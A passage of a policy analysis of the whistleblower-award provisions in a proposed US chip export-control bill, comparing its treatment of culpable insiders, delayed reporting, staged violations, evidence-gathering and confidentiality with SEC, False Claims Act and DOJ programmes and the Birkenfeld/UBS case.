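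Immunity also has to cover every charge the insider might face. In *Leniency, collusion, corruption, and whistleblowing*, Luz and Spagnolo (2017) studied cartels that also bribe officials. They expect leniency to achieve little if it leaves individuals open to other criminal charges, and suggest paying people who were not accomplices instead. A chip smuggler might face charges for export violations, fraud and money laundering, perhaps in two countries, so a promise from BIS alone would not reassure her much.

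Paying only insiders who took no part works well at a large server maker, where many employees may notice something odd. In a ring of five relatives who all took part, nobody would be eligible for a reward.

### What the American programmes allow

American programmes treat culpable insiders very differently.

| Programme | People who planned the violation | Minor participants | Compliance staff | Information obtained through a crime |
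|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | No share of money collected for what they planned; nothing if convicted of a related crime | Eligible, but the SEC can reduce the award | Usually a 120-day wait | Excluded if a US court finds that the method was criminal |
| False Claims Act | A court can reduce their share; nothing if convicted over their role | Eligible unless convicted over their role | No special rule | No express rule |
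| Justice Department pilot | Excluded | Eligible only if among the least culpable | Usually a 120-day wait | Excluded |
| Chip bill, both texts | Eligible | Eligible | Usually a 120-day wait | Excluded, with broad exceptions |

In a fact sheet, the US Department of Justice describes its pilot as stricter than the SEC's and FinCEN's programmes because it excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime, including people who knowingly profited from it. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)* (2025) confirms that this rule survived the department's 2025 revision. If the sales manager in the earlier example knowingly earned commission on smuggled servers, she would get nothing. A clerk who prepared a few false labels on her orders might still qualify.

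Under the pilot, the Department of Justice considers whether insiders excluded from awards qualify for a non-prosecution agreement, a promise not to charge someone who cooperates. They don't have to apply separately. Anyone who wants an award must give a full account of their own role, and hiding it disqualifies them.

Spagnolo notes that under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower loses her reward if a court convicts her for her part in the fraud. He concludes that the government has to offer immunity along with the reward if it wants participants to come forward.

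The chip bill has no rule about culpable insiders. An executive who designed a smuggling scheme could report it and claim an award. If BIS then collected a $50 million fine, the House Rules Committee text would require it to pay at least $5 million in awards, even if she was the only claimant. BIS could consider her guilt only when setting her percentage. The Senate text would let BIS refuse to pay her, but it does not list culpability among the factors that determine award size.

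Neither text offers immunity, so the executive could receive millions of dollars and still go to prison. The bill therefore offers planners large rewards but little assurance that reporting is safe.

Compliance staff can skip the bill's 120-day wait to prevent "significant financial harm" or if they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation. Oddly, the bill, unlike the pilot, has no exception for harm to national security.

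The same exceptions apply to information a whistleblower obtained by committing a crime. An employee who broke into a director's computer could apparently qualify by giving the files to her supervisor and waiting 120 days. IAPS suggests limiting the exceptions to compliance staff and others whose jobs gave them the information, which would close this loophole.

Congress could also deny planners any share of fines for conduct they directed, as the SEC does, and let BIS pay lesser participants a reduced award. The judge in the *Diamond Queen* pollution case similarly gave half the maximum award to a sailor who had taken part in the dumping. A sliding scale would suit small smuggling rings better than the pilot's near-total ban, because most people who know about such a ring are probably involved in it.

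### Bradley Birkenfeld and UBS

The best-known payment to an insider who took part in the wrongdoing went to Bradley Birkenfeld, an American private banker at UBS in Geneva from 2001 to 2005. UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, was helping wealthy Americans hide money from the IRS. In 2007 Birkenfeld told US authorities about the scheme. He asked for immunity, but the Justice Department refused.

In June 2008 Birkenfeld pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States. He had helped Igor Olenicoff, a Californian property developer, hide about $200 million. At his 2009 sentencing, a prosecutor acknowledged that the government would probably not have discovered the UBS scheme without him, but said he had concealed his own dealings with Olenicoff. Birkenfeld disputed this. The judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, ten more than prosecutors requested, and he served about two and a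 half years. Olenicoff paid $52 million in back taxes and penalties and received two years' probation.

UBS paid $780 million in February 2009 to avoid prosecution, and later that year the Swiss authorities agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts. In September 2012, a few weeks after Birkenfeld left prison, the IRS awarded him $104 million, about 13 per cent of what UBS had paid.

By 2018 about 56,000 taxpayers had declared foreign accounts through the IRS's offshore disclosure programmes and paid $11.1 billion in taxes, interest and penalties. Birkenfeld's information helped to start the campaign that made hiding money in Switzerland much riskier. He does not deserve credit for all of these disclosures and payments, since a 2010 law also made foreign banks report their American customers.

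The IRS could pay him because tax law denies an award to a convicted whistleblower only if he planned and initiated the evasion. His conviction would have disqualified him under the SEC's programme and the False Claims Act, as would his role under the Justice Department's pilot. The chip bill has no comparable rule that would exclude him.

Insiders could learn from the case that a participant can get rich from an award for reporting, but also that confessing without immunity can lead to prison. A smuggler's accountant would be wise to have a lawyer negotiate with the Justice Department before she tells BIS anything, because BIS cannot promise that she won't be prosecuted.

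### Waiting while the fine grows

Percentage rewards give any insider a reason to wait, and a culpable insider also keeps earning money from the scheme in the meantime. The risk that someone else will report first limits the delay.

Suppose each month of smuggling adds $10 million to the eventual fine, and the insider expects a 20 per cent share. Every month she waits adds $2 million to her possible award. If h is the chance each month that someone else exposes the scheme, then after n months she gains by waiting another month as long as:

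(1 − h) × (n + 1) > n

This is the same as n < (1 − h)/h. If h is 10 per cent, she waits nine months, by which time the fine has reached $90 million. If h is 25 per cent, she waits three months and the fine is $30 million. The formula leaves out interest and any reduction for lateness, both of which would make her report sooner.

Paying only the first person to report therefore shortens the delay, because everyone in the ring is more likely to hurry. The House text slightly weakens this effect by letting BIS divide an award among people who report the same case separately.

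BIS could also base the award only on shipments that left before the insider had a fair chance to report. If she learned of the scheme in January and reported it in October, she might earn a share of the fines for shipments up to the end of February. She could lie about when she found out, although her emails might show the real date.

Some delay is useful because an insider who takes two weeks to collect delivery records may make a much stronger case. Aubert and colleagues point out that rewards encourage people to gather and keep evidence. A short grace period would give insiders time to do this.

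### Creating a violation in order to report it

Grunewald argues that people would lose money by staging violations to earn rewards, which some critics fear they would do. If a group staged an illegal shipment and BIS fined it $10 million, the member who reported it would receive $1 million to $3 million, so the group would be $7 million to $9 million worse off.

The arithmetic is right only if the people who share the reward also pay the fine. Suppose the sales manager secretly arranges a $5 million sale to a front for a Chinese buyer, then reports her employer. BIS could fine the company up to $10 million, twice the value of the sale, and she could receive up to $3 million.

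The company would have trouble defending itself, because the law generally holds employers responsible for what staff do in their jobs. It also could not plead entrapment, which American law allows as a defence only when government agents induce the crime.

Grunewald recognises this possibility but considers it extremely unlikely, and knows of no example from other successful programmes. He adds that an attempt would at least show BIS where a company's checks are weak. The lack of examples is only partly reassuring, because a successful trap would look like an ordinary case. Other programmes also have rules against paying people who planned the violation, and the chip bill has none.

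Prison would be the main deterrent, since a wilful export violation can bring up to 20 years. If the manager regarded a prison sentence as equivalent to losing $10 million, a $3 million award would tempt her only if the chance of exposure was below about 23 per cent. For the minimum award of $1 million, the threshold would be 9 per cent. An investigation would examine who had arranged the sale, so her chance of exposure should be much higher than either figure.

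The argument for paying ringleaders does not apply when a salesperson deceives an honest employer. Fear of a trap may stop a company from joining a crime, but only if the company knows it is joining one.

Flat bounties are easier to abuse because they do not depend on a fine. If the government paid $500,000 for every smuggling case, a group could ship a single $300,000 server through a company with no other assets and then report it. Even if agents kept the server, the group would be $200,000 ahead.

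Real offenders might also treat the reward as a discount. If partners in a smuggling ring secretly shared a 30 per cent award, a $10 million fine would cost them only $7 million. Aubert and colleagues examine an extreme version, in which two companies break the law together and take turns reporting each other. If ρ is the chance that the authority would catch them anyway, F is the fine on each company and R is the reward, taking turns beats keeping quiet only if:

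R > (1 − 2ρ) × F

If the chance of being caught were 10 per cent, the reward would have to exceed 80 per cent of the partner's fine. A 30 per cent reward would be enough only if that chance were above 35 per cent. The model assumes the authority watches an industry closely after a report, so it would notice the trick. BIS might find it harder to watch smugglers who keep changing companies.

### What can a whistleblower lawfully take?

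An insider needs evidence, but she could lose her reward, her job or her freedom if she takes the wrong files. Since 2016, American law has protected people who give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The official must be American, so this protection would not cover a report to a foreign inspector under an AI treaty. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a computer to get the files.

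Outside these limits, stealing a trade secret can bring up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The chip bill would not help much, because it forbids retaliation only for "lawful" acts. An employer could argue that it fired a whistleblower for stealing files rather than for reporting.

Insiders could also break export law by sharing technical data. Exporting some chip designs requires a licence, and under US rules, showing them to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. An engineer preparing a report could therefore break the law by asking a friend who is a Chinese national to help her understand a controlled file.

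People abroad face their own countries' secrecy laws. Birkenfeld risked prosecution in Switzerland, where revealing bank customers' names was a crime. An engineer in Shenzhen who sent records from a sensitive project to BIS might face charges of passing state secrets abroad, which can bring life imprisonment.

The safest evidence is therefore usually whatever reveals the least beyond the violation itself. An invoice, a serial number and an email about the real buyer may prove diversion without revealing how a chip works. An engineer could report a covert training run by describing the project and naming the data centre. A copy of the model would add little to the report and could be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

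### Could the agency leak what it receives?

A collection of whistleblowers' reports would be a tempting target for spies and smugglers. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department. Officials could also leak the reports. Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, gave a journalist thousands of pages of confidential material, including banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and was sentenced to six months in prison in 2021.

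The chip bill's confidentiality section mainly protects the whistleblower's identity, so it would not cover a chip design that did not reveal who had sent it. Other federal laws make it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but criminal penalties do not stop foreign hackers from stealing those secrets.

Technical files could also leak from the foreign police with whom BIS may share reports. The Senate text lets BIS share reports with self-regulatory organisations too (industry bodies that regulate their own members). If BIS stored the technical files separately and gave foreign police only a warehouse address, a leak abroad would do much less damage.

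### A market in ways to evade the rules

An agency might want to hear about a weakness in its controls before anyone exploits it. Bug bounties work for software partly because a company can often fix a flaw within days, but BIS might need months to change a regulation or persuade another country to inspect shipments differently. Until then, a detailed report would show smugglers how to exploit the weakness.

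Paying for methods would also encourage people to invent them. If BIS offered $100,000 for a method and a smuggler offered $1 million, a dishonest inventor could sell it to both, and BIS would have paid her to develop something that helped a smuggler. Similarly, paying for copies of secretly trained models would encourage employees to steal them.

Paying only for confirmed violations removes most of this danger. Baker and colleagues suggest confirming allegations independently before paying, to guard against invented ones. The same rule means nobody is paid for a clever idea unless it leads investigators to a real breach. The chip bill goes further by requiring a fine, but paying for recovered servers would not create a market in methods either.

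The disadvantage is that an honest employee who spots a weakness before anyone exploits it earns nothing. BIS could hire vetted researchers to look for weaknesses under contract, with fixed pay and a duty of secrecy. They would not need to wait for a crime, and they would have less to gain from selling what they found.

### Asking for less at first

An online form could ask for a short description of the violation and forbid attachments containing designs, model weights or source code. Trained staff would then decide what evidence they needed and how to collect it. They could often get the documents from the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand them over, so the whistleblower would not have to take them.

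Both texts of the chip bill define original information as information a whistleblower provides without an official's request. If the manager first sent a brief description and BIS then asked for her shipping records, the records might not count towards her award. That risk would give her a reason to send everything at once, including secrets BIS did not need. Congress could prevent this by stating that answers to follow-up questions count as part of the original report.

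A secure website would suit most employees of American companies, but someone under surveillance would need to meet an official in person. The official would need enough technical knowledge to recognise which files to leave alone.
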